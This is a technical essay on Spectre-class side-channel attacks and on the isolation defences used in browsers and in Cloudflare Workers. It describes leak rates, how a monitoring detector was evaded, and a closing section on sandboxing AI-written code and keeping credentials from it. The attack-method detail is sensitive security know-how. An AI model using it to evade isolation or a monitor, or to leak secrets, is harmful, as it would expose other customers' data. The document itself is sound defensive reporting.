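Masking cannot stop a victim from leaking its own data, since the victim is allowed to read it. Swivel addresses this with two versions. The lower-overhead, randomised version puts each sandbox at an unpredictable address and clears the processor's jump predictions when execution enters the sandbox (and, in the software-only design, when it leaves). This makes the attack harder but does not eliminate it, and Disselkoen and colleagues compare this protection to that of separate processes. The stricter, deterministic version is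 meant to eliminate the attack. Its software-only design turns conditional branches into indirect jumps, because software can clear the processor's predictions for jumps but not those for branches. Its other design uses security features in Intel's 11th-generation processors, including memory protection keys, and redirects reads made after a wrong guess to an empty page.

The table gives the slowdowns on the programs from SPEC 2006, a standard set of processor benchmarks, that can run as WebAssembly.

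| Protection | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Swivel, software only, randomised | at most 10.3% |
| Swivel with Intel hardware, randomised | at most 6.1% |
| Swivel, software only, deterministic | 3.3–86.1%, average 47.3% |
| Swivel with Intel hardware, deterministic | 8.0–240.2%, average 96.3% |
| Barriers that stop speculation in the sandbox | 1.8×–7.3× |
| Barrier before every memory read | 7.3×–19.6× |

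An average slowdown of 47% is substantial, but an operator might accept it for a program that handles valuable secrets. A cloud company might also prefer it to strict process isolation, for which Cloudflare's estimate is much higher, though that estimate concerns a different workload.

Swivel's guarantee covers wrong guesses about branches, jumps and function returns, but not Variant 4, which V8's developers could not repair in software. Swivel also assumes that the compiler, runtime and operating system have no relevant bugs, and that the operator has installed the latest processor updates. In every design except the deterministic one that uses Intel's hardware, the operator has to turn off hyperthreading, which lets two programs run on one core at once. The operator can check that setting, but Swivel also assumes that the jump predictor stores only the lower 32 bits of an address, which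 is harder to check because it depends on the chip's internal design. The designs that use Intel's hardware account only for leaks through the data cache, although other parts of a processor can leak too. If a customer's program reveals secrets through its timing in normal operation, the customer has to fix it.

### What a proof can add

Other researchers have tried to replace design arguments like Swivel's with mathematical proofs. *Exorcising Spectres with Secure Compilers* (2019) used formal definitions of security to prove that some defences in major compilers are secure and others are insecure. *SpecIBT* (2026) describes a formally verified defence and identifies mispredicted jumps and function returns as particularly powerful routes for an attacker. Some of the work has a narrower purpose, such as *Serberus* (2023), which protects cryptographic code, not code that an attacker may have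 written.

Even after years of work by many developers, the Linux kernel still sometimes falls to Spectre attacks, including some that can read all of memory. *SpecIBT* attributes such failures to implementation mistakes, poor compromises between security and speed, and attacker models and assumptions that are unclear or too optimistic. A proof can rule out many mistakes in the part of the system it covers, and writing one requires an explicit attacker model. A proof covering the whole compiler would probably have caught the V8 optimisation that deleted the masks. However, proofs still depend on assumptions about the processor.

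### Branch Target Reuse

In September 2026 VUSec, a security research group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, published *Branch Target Reuse*, which describes an attack that exploited an assumption of this kind. The attack involves just-in-time compilers, which translate a program into machine code while it runs. These compilers regularly discard old machine code and put new code in the same memory. The processor runs the new code correctly, but it may keep its predictions about jumps into the old code. If it follows one of those predictions, it can speculatively enter the new code partway through a sequence that the compiler meant to run from the beginning. When that sequence is a mask followed by a read, the processor can perform the read without the mask.

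The processors affected come from Intel, AMD and Arm, as Kovacs (2026), in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*, reported. VUSec examined three products and got a different distance with each:

- **Linux.** The kernel compiles small filter programs written in a language called cBPF. VUSec built two complete attacks on this compiler, one of which also defeated an optional hardening setting. On recent Intel processors with the enabled defences in place, the researchers read kernel memory at 8 bytes per second and recovered the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password. OpenNET's *BTR* (2026) puts the time needed at three to five minutes.
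- **SpiderMonkey.** In Firefox's engine, the old predictions survived on Intel processors, and VUSec estimated a possible leak of tens of bytes per second. The researchers did not build a complete attack on the browser.
- **GraalVM.** The strictest sandbox in Oracle's runtime masks every memory access by untrusted code, specifically to stop Spectre. VUSec found that a stale prediction could in principle take the processor past the mask. In the experiments, GraalVM's own compilation and memory clean-up erased the predictions too soon for an attack to work, but VUSec doubts that this obstacle is fundamental.

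The hardware vendors acknowledged the findings and replied that software should clear old predictions using methods processors already provide. The Linux kernel now does so on all cores when a cBPF program takes over memory that previously held executed code, and it tries to avoid such reuse. According to OpenNET, the fix entered Linux in early July, almost three months before publication, and reached several older supported versions. Oracle chose to randomise where GraalVM places compiled code, which makes an attack less predictable but does not remove the old predictions. Mozilla treats running sites in separate processes as its main defence, though VUSec says Firefox had not yet fully deployed it.

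These results show that particular implementations fail and that one common assumption is false, but not that hardening cannot work. GraalVM's masks work if execution reaches them from the intended starting point. Mcilroy and colleagues had already warned in 2019 that masks fail when a mispredicted jump lands elsewhere. A compiler can account for this. Swivel's software-only design already clears jump predictions whenever execution enters or leaves a sandbox, a measure similar to Linux's fix. VUSec did not examine Swivel, so the claim that its design would withstand the attack is an inference.

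Branch Target Reuse does greater damage to confidence in proofs. Mcilroy and colleagues' model represents a program as a fixed list of instructions, so it cannot describe a prediction that remains after the code it was made for has been replaced. A correct proof in that model could still miss the attack. Researchers can add replaced code to their models now that they know it matters, but the discovery came more than eight years after the disclosure of Spectre, in products whose developers had worked on defences against it. If an operator's customers share a process, one such omission can expose all of them. Separate processes for each customer would not have stopped the Linux attack, though, because the vulnerable compiler was in the kernel that those processes share.

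## How browsers moved the boundary to the process

V8's developers could not stop JavaScript from reading the memory of its own process, so Chrome's developers changed what they kept in that memory. Chromium's *Post-Spectre Threat Model Re-Think* (2018) says they must assume that active web content can read its process's entire address space, which is all the memory the process can access. Active content means JavaScript, WebAssembly and anything else on a page that runs as a program.

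### What the new assumption changed

Browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which forbids a page from reading another page's data unless the two have the same origin, meaning the same protocol, host name and port. Chrome continued to enforce this policy inside each process and refused any page that openly tried to break it, but the developers stopped relying on that refusal to keep data secret.

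Their assumption leads to a simple condition. Let P be the parties whose code runs in a process, and D the data in its memory. The process is safe against a Spectre-class attack from within only if

every party in P may read everything in D.

If a process fails this test, the browser has to move a party to another process or keep the data out. These remedies work against any kind of processor guess that exposes only the attacker's own process, including Variant 4, which V8 could not repair, and kinds that nobody has discovered yet. Chrome's developers left attacks on other processes out of their threat model because only the hardware and the operating system can restore the boundary between processes.

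The condition also applies to data that the browser itself brings into a page's process. Chrome's developers wanted the browser to copy a saved password or card number there only after the user made a deliberate gesture and a more trusted process confirmed it. They thought Chrome did this fairly well. The main exception was that it put usernames and passwords into the page's process before the gesture and only hid them from the page's scripts.

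Chrome's developers warned that other software might need similar measures, such as a document viewer that opens several files containing scripts in one process.

### Site Isolation step by step

Chrome had used several processes for a decade. A privileged browser process coordinates the others, and renderer processes with few rights turn web code into visible pages. This protected the user's computer from web pages but did much less to protect one site from another. An attacker's page could load a victim's page in an embedded frame or a pop-up, and both might then run in the same renderer. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how Chrome closed this gap by locking each renderer to a single site.

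A site is a protocol plus a registrable domain, the part of a host name that someone can register, such as example.com or example.co.uk. Anything in front of that domain makes no difference, and nor does the port. The definition is therefore looser than that of an origin:

| Two pages | Same origin? | Same site? |
|---|---|---|
| https on example.com and https on example.net | No | No |
| http on example.com and https on example.com | No | No |
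| https on mail.example.com and https on shop.example.com | No | Yes |
| https on example.com, through two different ports | No | Yes |

Locking each process to a single origin would have been stricter, but it could have broken pages that change their declared domain while running. Browsers allow this change so that a page can work directly with other pages on the same site. Reis and colleagues reported that up to 13.4% of page loads did this.

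Under Site Isolation, when a frame goes to a new address, the browser process works out the site and gives the page to a renderer locked to that site. This increased the share of navigations that switch processes from 5.73% to 56%.

Embedded frames, such as advertisements and video players, required the most disruptive changes, because rendering engines had been designed to keep all of a page's frames in one process. Suppose a page from a.com embeds a page from b.com, which in turn embeds another page from a.com. Chrome runs both a.com pages in one process, because their scripts may access each other's pages directly, and runs the b.com page in a second process. Each process has a placeholder for any frame that runs elsewhere. A script can send messages through the placeholder, and the browser process forwards them. The placeholder contains none of the other page's content, nor even its full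 address, which may include private details.

Each renderer draws only its own frames, and a separate process combines them into the displayed page. Ordinary features also had to keep sites' data separate. When a user searches for a word on the page, for example, the browser process collects results from every renderer and must not reveal to one site whether the word appears in another site's frame.

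Separate processes do not meet the condition on their own, because pages can legitimately request files from other sites. A malicious page could request a private document as if it were an image. The browser would fail to display it, but the document would already be in the attacker's process. Chrome therefore uses a filter called Cross-Origin Read Blocking to check responses before they reach the renderer. The filter withholds HTML, XML and JSON, which often carry private data and rarely have a legitimate use as embedded files.

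Servers often mislabel files, and many JavaScript libraries arrive labelled as HTML. The filter therefore reads the beginning of a response and blocks it only if the content matches the label. Filtering by label alone would have blocked 20% of responses, but with this check the filter blocks less than 1%. The drawback is that Chrome lets a file through when it can't confirm that the content matches the label. A site's developers can avoid this by sending a header that makes the browser rely on the label.

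These measures are enough against an attacker who can only read memory. An attacker who has taken over a renderer through a bug can also lie, for example by claiming to be another site to get its cookies. The browser process therefore keeps its own record of which site each renderer is locked to. It checks requests for cookies, passwords, stored data and permissions against that record and can shut down a renderer that asks for another site's data.

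These checks were the original purpose of the project. Reis and colleagues found 94 bugs reported between 2014 and 2018 that let an attacker bypass the same-origin policy, and Site Isolation contains such bugs within its limits. Chrome received nine reports of this kind in the six months before the launch and two in the six months after. The numbers are small, but they suggest the design was worth having even without Spectre.

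### What it cost

In their conference talk *Site Isolation*, Oskov and Reis date the feature's desktop launch to May 2018, with Chrome 67. The launch came four months after Spectre was disclosed, but the work had taken five years. About 350 people contributed, adding or changing some 450,000 lines of code. A browser maker that began in January 2018 could not have matched Chrome's date.

Reis and colleagues measured the cost over two weeks in October 2018 by comparing equal groups of Windows users with and without Site Isolation.

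| Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Renderer processes, median | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Renderer processes, 99th percentile | 35.0 | 52.7 |
| Memory per renderer, median | 87.2 MB | 42.3 MB |
| Total browser memory, median | 610 MB | 685 MB |
| Total browser memory, 99th percentile | 5,777 MB | 6,274 MB |
| Time until a page shows content, 25th percentile | 457 ms | 467 ms |
| The same after pressing back or forward | 177 ms | 227 ms |

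Total memory use rose by 9–13%, much less than the number of processes did, because Chrome was dividing the same work among smaller renderers. Chrome also shares processes between frames from the same site and keeps a spare process ready for the next page. A single open tab offers fewer chances to share processes, and in a separate test of individual pages, one that needed ten processes used 89% more memory.

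The 9–13% figure depends on how people browse. The median user had six sites open, and each renderer was already a large program, so the figure is a poor guide to the overhead of separating thousands of small programs on a server.

Where Site Isolation was on, Chrome's developers also regained some lost performance and features by removing V8's masks and restoring precise clocks and SharedArrayBuffer. They later restricted SharedArrayBuffer. According to Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation*, a page can use it only if all the content it loads from other origins has opted in to being in the same process.

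Phones have less memory, and their users generally have one active tab, so there are fewer processes to share. Oskov and Reis report that Chrome 77 brought a partial version of Site Isolation to Android in September 2019, covering sites where users enter passwords. Chrome has since added other sites, including those where the user logs in through another company's account. The remaining sites can share a process that isn't locked to one site, but that process isn't allowed to request data belonging to the isolated sites. Android devices with less than about 2 GB of memory don't get Site Isolation.

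### Firefox and Safari

Firefox's equivalent, Fission, was introduced on desktop computers in 2021, according to Mozilla (2026), three years after Chrome launched its version. Its status on Android is easy to misread. *Site Isolation (Fission) now appears to be active in Firefox on Android* (2026), a forum post from January, quotes release notes for Firefox 147 that promise the safeguards "already in use by desktop Firefox" and concludes that isolation was on by default.

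Mozilla's staff later explained that version 147 had brought the new architecture to Android but that site isolation was turned off in the release version. Users could opt in to partial isolation, which separates only sites that Firefox classifies as high-value. Mozilla intends to make isolation the default and asked testers about crashes, memory and battery life. One tester replied in September that the browser had become much slower and used more power. In November a user of version 159 reported that the option had disappeared.

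Safari, which uses the WebKit engine, is further behind. WebKit's developers define a site the same way Chrome's do. According to WebKit's *Site Isolation*, a frame from another site loads in the same process as the page that embeds it when isolation is off. The developers planned to put each site's frames in separate processes, then fix the features this broke, and finally recover the lost speed. In January 2025 they were on the second step. The following month, Wilander (2025) opened a public entry for the project, *Process isolation for cross-site frames (Site Isolation)*, and noted that Apple had been tracking the work internally for quite some time.

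Site isolation in WebKit was apparently still off by default in June 2026. The WebKit bug report *Update all bots to use `--site-isolation-enabled-by-default`* (Jenner, 2026) describes a new test setting that simulates turning it on for everyone. Chrome on iPhones also uses WebKit, so it lacks the protection that Chrome has on a laptop.

WebKit's developers face the same constraint on data as Chrome's. They can fix some broken features by sending information about a page to every process in advance, but they advise against sending sensitive information this way because speculative attacks could read it in those processes.

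### Spook.js and the pages that still shared a process

Site Isolation left some data exposed by design. Pages could still load images, video, scripts and style sheets from other sites, so private data in those files could end up in an attacker's process. Chrome extensions shared processes with one another to save memory. Pages on the same site could also share a process, even if different people controlled them.

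*Spook.js* (2021), by Agarwal, O'Connell and colleagues, showed how serious these gaps were. Röttger and Janc at Google had published a working JavaScript attack earlier that year, but it could read only one 4 GiB region of memory and did not reach data from other websites. Spook.js could read the renderer's entire address space, even though V8 confined references to one such region. On Intel and Apple processors it leaked about 500 bytes per second with roughly 96% accuracy. At that rate, an attacker who has located a 128-bit key can read it in about a thirtieth of a second.

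The attacker needed a page on the same site as the victim's, which can be easy to get. Many universities, for example, let staff and students publish personal pages under the university's domain. Agarwal and colleagues put their program on such a page, with the IT department's agreement, and recovered bank account numbers and pay data from the university's personnel portal in a neighbouring tab. They also recovered login details autofilled by Chrome's password manager, the kind of data that Chrome's developers had worried about in 2018.

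Separating user content from a company's main domain is a sensible precaution, but it can fail if that content then shares a process with an attacker's page. Google stored images uploaded to google.com on a second domain, where they could share a process with personal pages made on Google Sites. The researchers used a malicious Google Sites page to recover an uploaded image.

In the most damaging result, an extension with no permissions recovered the master password for LastPass, a password manager, from the LastPass extension. This password unlocks every other password in the account. Edge and Brave, which share Chrome's code, were also vulnerable. Firefox groups pages by site in the same way, but the researchers did not adapt the attack to it.

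Google responded in July 2021 by giving extensions separate processes. It also extended Site Isolation to sites where people log in through another provider (The Hacker News, 2021). Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers, told The Record that the change stopped the attack on extensions but not the other attacks. In *New CPU side-channel attack takes aim at Chrome's Site Isolation feature*, Genkin also rejected the idea that Spook.js had broken Site Isolation, because "sites that are properly isolated remain out of reach". Genkin blamed the assumption that all pages on a domain trust one another.

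### Apple's browser and processors

Genkin and Yuval Yarom, another of the Spook.js researchers, later studied Apple's devices. *iLeakage* (Kim, van Schaik and colleagues, 2023) showed that a malicious page in Safari could recover data from unrelated sites, including the contents of a Gmail inbox, a YouTube viewing history and passwords filled in by a password manager. The attack worked without a precise clock. It also affected other browsers on iPhones and iPads, because all browsers on those devices had to use WebKit at the time.

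The researchers had told Apple in September 2022, more than a year before they published. When they published, Apple had a fix for Macs only. It was off by default and marked as unstable. Apple told reporters that it would address the problem in a later software release.

Two further attacks, published in January 2025, exploited newer kinds of processor prediction. *SLAP*, by Kim, Genkin and Yarom, showed that recent Apple processors predict the address a program will read next, and used this to recover email content and browsing behaviour from Safari. *FLOP*, by Kim, Chuang and colleagues, showed that later Apple chips also predict the value a read will return. Its attacks on Safari and Chrome recovered location history, calendar events and credit card information. Apple told the researchers that it planned to address the problems in a security update, and said publicly that it saw no immediate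 risk to its users.

Spook.js and iLeakage both read memory that the language should have protected, and in both cases the victim's data was in the attacker's process. To attack a web page in Chrome, Spook.js had to run on a page from the victim's own site. iLeakage could run on an unrelated site, because Safari could put pages from different sites in the same process. Chrome's process isolation therefore prevented most websites from being used to attack a given page, but it did not slow the leak once attacker and victim shared a process.

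Browser makers can restrict each process further, to a single origin. Google lists process isolation by origin among the security changes in Chrome 141, and Chromium's developers describe a setting that isolates all origins except those that opt out. Where this isolation applies, the university's personal pages and its personnel portal run in separate processes because they have different host names.

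Even that would not protect a page from code it includes. Many pages load scripts from advertisers or analytics companies, and those scripts run in the page's process with the page's rights. Chrome's developers acknowledged in 2018 that an origin would remain vulnerable to a hostile script it included. The origin's owner would have to remove the script, or put it in a frame from another site and pass it only the data it needs.

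## What happened where cloud platforms kept customers in one process

Site Isolation was practical for Chrome because its median user had only six sites open. Cloudflare Workers, which runs customers' JavaScript and WebAssembly, has to fit thousands of programs onto each machine. So Cloudflare kept many customers in each process and tried to make Spectre-class attacks too slow to be worthwhile. Researchers working with the company tested this approach twice, and the second time they leaked a secret from one program to another on the live service.

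### Why the customers share a process

A typical cloud company can run a little-used program on one machine in a huge data centre. Cloudflare runs every customer's program in all its locations, to keep it close to its users, and some locations have room for only a few machines. Each machine must therefore hold thousands of active programs, with at most a couple of megabytes of memory for each. Cloudflare considers that hardly enough for a call stack, let alone the rest of a process.

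Isolates also save processor time. Many of the programs work for less than a millisecond at a time, and one core can switch between thousands of customers in a second. Switching between processes takes more work than switching between isolates, and each program would also have to exchange messages with the runtime across a process boundary. This extra work accounts for Cloudflare's tenfold estimate for strict process isolation.

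The number of customers sharing a process has since grown. When Schwarzl, Borrello and colleagues assessed the platform in *Dynamic Process Isolation* (2021), one process held programs from up to 2,000 customers. By 2026, Cloudflare put the figure at tens of thousands. The company runs several copies of its runtime on each machine and assigns customers to them by how far it trusts them. For example, a customer on the free plan never shares a process with a large corporate customer. This keeps an anonymous attacker away from some of the most valuable data, but it does not separate free customers from one another.

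### A clock that stops

Cloudflare stops the clock on Workers while a program computes. A program that reads the clock gets the time of its last input or output, so readings taken before and after a million repetitions of an operation are identical. Cloudflare also forbids threads and shared memory. Browser makers made their clocks coarser but could not have gone this far, because existing web pages depend on running clocks, threads and shared memory.

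The frozen clock closely resembles Lipner's virtual time and has the same weakness, since time is still available outside the system. Programs on Workers answer requests from the internet, so whoever sends a request can time the answer. A program that can contact other computers can also use one of them as a clock. Network delays make these measurements noisy, but Cloudflare acknowledges that an attacker can average out the noise by repeating them.

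Cloudflare therefore aimed to slow attacks down. It compares this with cryptography, where an attacker could in principle try every key but would need far too long. It also argues that each delay makes further delays possible. If an attack takes hours, the company has time to notice it and can also restart the runtime every day, which moves everything in memory and forces the attacker to start searching for secrets again.

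Comparing Spectre defenses with cryptography overstates how reliable the defenses are. Each extra bit in a key doubles the work of trying every key, so a designer can choose the safety margin in advance. But the time a Spectre attack takes depends on how well the best available technique detects a faint signal, and that technique may improve.

### The detector

Cloudflare's other main defence, Dynamic Process Isolation, tries to detect attacks in progress. It monitors the processor's performance counters, which record events such as mispredicted branches. A Spectre variant 1 attack has to cause these mispredictions repeatedly. When a program's counters look suspicious, Cloudflare moves the program into its own process, where the operating system's defences apply.

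A flagged program keeps working after it is moved into its own process, so a false alarm makes the platform less efficient but breaks nothing. Cloudflare could therefore accept a detector that raised some false alarms. If the detector flagged every program, the platform would have strict process isolation plus the detector's overhead. Schwarzl and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of 0.61% and an overhead of 2%. They concluded in 2021 that the detector gave statistically the same security as strict process isolation and fully mitigated Spectre attacks between customers.

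That conclusion went further than the tests could support. The detector caught the researchers' own attack and several published demonstrations, none of which was designed to evade it. The researchers also considered a version of their attack that spread out its activity to avoid detection, but they estimated that it would leak only about one bit per hour.

### The first assessment

The attack in the 2021 paper leaked 120 bits per hour. Researchers at Graz University of Technology, whose staff had helped discover Spectre, developed it with Cloudflare in 2019 and early 2020. They had the runtime's source code and ran it on their own machines.

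Kenton Varda, the architect of Workers and a co-author of the paper, explained in Cloudflare's *Dynamic Process Isolation* (2021) why a real attack would be slower. The test machine had no other work, while a real one would be handling hundreds or thousands of requests at once. The timing server was also on the test machine. The test attack read some bits it should not have had access to, but it did not have to find valuable ones first. Cloudflare restarted all its processes at least once a week, so a secret might move before an attacker could reach it.

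Varda still thought these obstacles were not a sufficient defence, and Cloudflare deployed the detector. The paper concluded that the attack posed no immediate threat but showed that language-level isolation was not enough. It added that slow demonstrations like this one often need only more engineering to become practical.

### The attack on the live service

Martin Schwarzl, the first author of that paper, later joined Cloudflare and did some of this engineering with colleagues there and at the University of Edinburgh. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the live service with all its defences switched on. The researchers did the work in 2024 and early 2025 and published it in August 2026. They controlled both the attacking program and the victim, in which they had placed a login token. The attack recovered the token, and the researchers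 accessed no customer's data.

The attack leaked up to 12 bits per second, or 43,200 bits per hour, which is 360 times the earlier rate. Accuracy averaged 99.16%. Conditions were favourable, since the researchers worked at night on a machine using 10–25% of its processor capacity and again had a clock close to the attacking program. The attack succeeded less often when the machine was busier, but Schwarzl and Pedersen report that it remained feasible under heavy load, though slower.

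The detector moved a suspicious program into its own process only after the program had finished a run, which was too late because this attack could leak the secret within a single run. The researchers also found that the counters separated attacks from legitimate programs less clearly than the earlier tests had suggested.

Schwarzl and Pedersen, writing for Cloudflare, call this detection failure a limitation in the implementation, but the paper they co-wrote concludes that the flaws are fundamental to the approach. Both descriptions are partly right. Cloudflare can make a detector act sooner, but it cannot ensure that every attack looks different from ordinary work, because the attacker writes the program and can change its behaviour.

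Cloudflare found no indicators that anyone had used the attack over the previous three years. This is weak evidence that nobody did, because the company's own detector missed the researchers' attack and ordinary log files do not record Spectre attacks. Cloudflare still writes in its *Security model* that it has been unable to develop a remote timing attack that works in production, a statement the 2026 paper contradicts.

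### How long it takes to leak a key

The raw rate of 12 bits per second includes some wrong bits. If each bit is wrong with probability *p*, the usable information is the raw rate multiplied by 1 − H(*p*), where H is the binary entropy from Lampson's problem. With *p* = 0.01, H(*p*) is about 0.081, so the usable rate is

12 × (1 − 0.081) ≈ 11 bits per second.

At 11 bits per second, leaking a 256-bit key takes about 23 seconds. At the old raw rate of 120 bits per hour, it takes about 2.1 hours, even without allowing for errors.

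| | First assessment | Second assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Period of the research | 2019 and early 2020 | 2024 and early 2025 |
| Test system | Local copy, otherwise idle | Live service, at night |
| Raw leakage rate | 120 bits per hour | up to 12 bits per second |
| One pass over a 256-bit key | 2 hours 8 minutes | 21 seconds |
| Raw leakage in 24 hours | 360 bytes | about 130 kilobytes |

The 23-second figure is idealized. It assumes that errors are independent and equally likely for zeros and ones, and that the sender adds the best possible error-correcting code. The last assumption is reasonable for a covert channel but not for this attack, because the victim does not add error correction to its key. A single pass over the key would leave about 2.6 wrong bits on average and would be entirely correct only about 8% of the time.

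The attacker can make up for this by reading each bit more than once. Taking the majority of three readings reduces the error rate per bit to

3*p*² − 2*p*³ ≈ 0.0003,

which gives about a 93% chance of getting all 256 bits right. This takes 64 seconds, still very little time for a key that may remain valid for months.

The calculation also leaves out the time needed to prepare the attack and find the key. It assumes the key stays in place and the machine stays quiet enough for the highest rate. If these factors made the attack ten times slower, the three readings would take about 11 minutes. Daily restarts limited the first attack to at most 360 bytes between restarts, but they offer much less protection against an attack that could finish within minutes of a restart.

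### Memory protection keys

Cloudflare's most important repair was to separate isolates within the shared process using memory protection keys, a hardware feature it began using for this purpose in September 2025. Each page of memory, the unit in which the processor manages access, carries a 4-bit number, so there are 16 possible keys. The Linux kernel documentation's *Memory Protection Keys* describes a 32-bit register that holds two bits for each key. One bit disables all access to data under that key, and the other disables only writing. Each thread has its own settings, and a program can change them without having the kernel rewrite its memory tables, so switching keys is much faster than switching processes.

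V8 already used some of the processor's memory protection keys to protect the code that its compilers generate, which left Cloudflare with about 12. Cloudflare assigns one of these keys to each isolate's heap. When a thread runs one customer's isolate, the processor blocks access to heaps with other keys. If the keys are assigned at random, two isolates share one with probability 1/12, so the hardware blocks a read of another isolate's heap about 92% of the time.

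A blocked read normally causes an error. Corry and Gupta explain that Cloudflare then stops the script and investigates. A speculative read causes no such error, because the processor discards the instruction before the error can take effect. The defence therefore depends on whether the processor withholds the data during speculation.

Early processors with protection keys did not always enforce them during speculative execution, which let Canella and colleagues bypass the keys in 2018. Intel states that in its newer processors, a read blocked by a key returns no data, even speculatively, and leaves no trace in the cache. On older processors, a blocked read can still speculatively return data that is already in the fastest cache.

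Cloudflare's attack ran on AMD Zen 2 and Zen 3 processors, which Intel's statement does not cover. *Unlimited Lives* (2022) reports that AMD has supported protection keys only since Zen 3, so any Zen 2 machines still running customers' code would need another defence. An operator copying Cloudflare's design should therefore check whether each processor has protection keys and what it does with a blocked speculative read.

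The keys also depend on the language sandbox. On Intel and AMD processors, ordinary machine code can change the register that controls access, so an attacker who can run machine code could unlock every heap. *Unlimited Lives* concludes that the keys cannot provide secure isolation without further controls on changes to the register. JavaScript and WebAssembly programs cannot change the register directly unless a bug in V8 lets them run their own machine code.

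### The V8 Sandbox and the rotating keys

Cloudflare's second fix was to adopt the V8 Sandbox. V8 already stored most references as short offsets, but some objects still contained full 64-bit addresses, and the attack exploited one of these. The V8 Sandbox replaces such addresses with offsets or with entries in a protected table. In 2024, V8's developers announced that the sandbox was no longer experimental and put its overhead at about 1% or less on typical workloads.

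At first, every isolate in a process had to share one V8 Sandbox, so their heaps together would have had to fit into 4 GiB, far too little for thousands of customers. Cloudflare paid the software company Igalia to change V8 so that one process could contain many sandboxes, and Cloudflare now gives each isolate its own. Each sandbox reserves 8 GiB of address space but uses much less physical memory.

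Giving each isolate its own sandbox creates a shortage of addresses. An ordinary Linux process has 128 TiB of them, enough for at most 16,384 sandboxes of 8 GiB. V8 normally also leaves 32 GiB of empty addresses as a guard beside a sandbox, because a corrupted array index can reach that far:

2³² elements × 8 bytes = 32 GiB.

With a guard of that size next to each sandbox, only about 3,300 would fit.

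Cloudflare solved this by packing the sandboxes together and assigning their keys in rotation, so that no two sandboxes within 32 GiB of each other have the same key. An out-of-range array index can then reach only memory with a different key, which raises the protection against this kind of access from 92% to 100%.

Corry and Gupta limit that 100% to attackers who corrupt data inside a sandbox. An attacker who found another way to read from any address in the process could still reach the sandboxes under the same key, which would be about 1,000 isolates in a process with 12,000 isolates and 12 keys. The hardware might stop an attacker looking for one particular customer's secret, but an attacker willing to take any customer's secret would still have many potential victims.

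Schwarzl and colleagues confirmed in a local test that the V8 Sandbox stops the attack they published in 2026. They warn that V8 contains many objects its developers have not yet converted, and that other variants of Spectre might work. V8's developers also promise less than Cloudflare needs, because they designed the sandbox to stop writes, not reads.

### What Cloudflare concedes

Cloudflare's third repair extended its detector to cover long-running programs and those that communicate heavily. The company is also investigating whether a program's communication pattern could reveal that it is using an outside clock. Cloudflare cannot prevent programs from contacting an attacker's computers as long as customers need internet access.

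Schwarzl and Pedersen concede that neither the V8 Sandbox nor the protection keys are a complete defence against Spectre. They say the keys strictly reduce what can leak, but there are only a limited number of them and the runtime has to manage them carefully. The research paper concludes that Cloudflare's restricted clocks and detector were insufficient and that isolation needs hardware support.

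This is strong evidence against relying on those software defences alone, because Cloudflare's own staff helped produce it and the attack worked on the live service. It is weaker evidence against the repaired platform, where the published attack no longer works and an attacker would need both a new way to read memory and a way around the keys. Still, the researchers in 2021 also had a defence that stopped every attack they tried, and a better attack followed within a few years.

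Schwarzl and colleagues discuss LeakLess, a system that keeps secrets in a separate process or on another machine and inserts them into outgoing requests when needed. Even if a program can read its whole process, it finds no keys to steal. However, developers have to mark which data is secret, and LeakLess does not help when a program must work directly on confidential data, such as the text of a customer's message.

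### Isolates for code that AI writes

In March 2026 Cloudflare opened a public trial of Dynamic Workers, which lets a program on its platform start another isolate with code supplied at runtime. Varda, Pai and Gupta present this in *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster* as a way to run code from AI models. An agent can write one short program that calls several services and returns only the final result, so the model doesn't have to read the intermediate ones.

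Varda and colleagues compare isolates with containers, which take hundreds of milliseconds to start and use hundreds of megabytes of memory. Because containers start slowly, developers may reuse one for several tasks, which can expose one task's data to the next. An isolate is light enough to create for each request and then discard.

Zite, whose customers build business applications by describing them to a chatbot, runs each automation in its own Cloudflare Dynamic Worker. These applications connect to payment services, databases and calendars. Antony Toron, Zite's chief technology officer, says the company handles millions of execution requests a day this way. Dynamic Workers can also run Python and WebAssembly, but Cloudflare recommends JavaScript for short AI-written programs because it loads and runs faster.

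Varda and colleagues acknowledge that isolates are harder to secure than virtual machines and that security bugs are more common in V8 than in typical hypervisors. They respond by adding layers of defence, including rapid updates, protection keys, separate groups for riskier customers and a system that scans code for malicious patterns. On side channels, they say only that Cloudflare has worked with leading researchers on new defences against Spectre. They wrote this five months before Cloudflare published the attack on its live service, although Cloudflare had deployed the protection keys by then.

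Two features of Dynamic Workers could reduce the danger. First, a developer can block a program's internet access, which removes the most obvious outside clock. Some timing information may remain if the developer lets the program call another service that reveals the time, or if an attacker can measure how long the program takes to answer. Second, the programs can be short-lived, which limits how much each one can leak. At the rate measured in 2026, a program that runs for one second could leak at most about 12 bits, even if it needed no time to prepare. A series of such programs could leak more if they all had access to the same secret.

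Cloudflare also lets developers keep passwords and access keys away from AI-written code. The program that started the isolate can intercept the isolate's outgoing requests and add the credentials to them. Varda and colleagues conclude that the agent cannot leak the credentials because it never receives them. This is a good defence against a model that prints or misuses a key.

It is less certain against a side channel. According to the same article, a one-off Dynamic Worker usually runs on the same thread as the program that created it, and so in the same process. If the parent program holds the credential in memory, the credential is behind a protection key and the V8 Sandbox but not a process boundary. Keeping the credential in a separate service, as LeakLess does, would remove it from the memory that an in-process Spectre attack can reach.

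Developers who run Cloudflare's technology themselves get less protection. Cloudflare publishes an open-source version of its runtime, called workerd, but warns in the documentation that it "is not a hardened sandbox" and tells developers to put it inside something stronger, such as a virtual machine, before running code that may be malicious. For agents that need a full Linux environment, Cloudflare also sells the Sandbox SDK, which uses virtual machines to separate one sandbox from another, according to its documentation.

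## What processes, containers and virtual machines stop, and what they still share

Two isolates in one process share an address space, so one wrong guess by the processor can expose one isolate's memory to the other. Processes, containers and virtual machines each have their own address space, but those on the same machine still share a chip and rely on the same kernel or hypervisor. An attacker can time operations on the shared hardware, or try to make the kernel or hypervisor speculatively access memory that only it can reach.

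### What neighbours share at each layer

The table compares two neighbours at each layer. They run on the same machine in every row except the last. The last-level cache is the largest cache on a processor, and the processor's cores usually share it.

| Neighbours | Address space | Kernel | Processor core | Last-level cache | Memory | Storage and network services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolates in one process | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared |
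| Processes | Separate | Shared | Shared | Shared | Same chips, some of the same pages | Shared |
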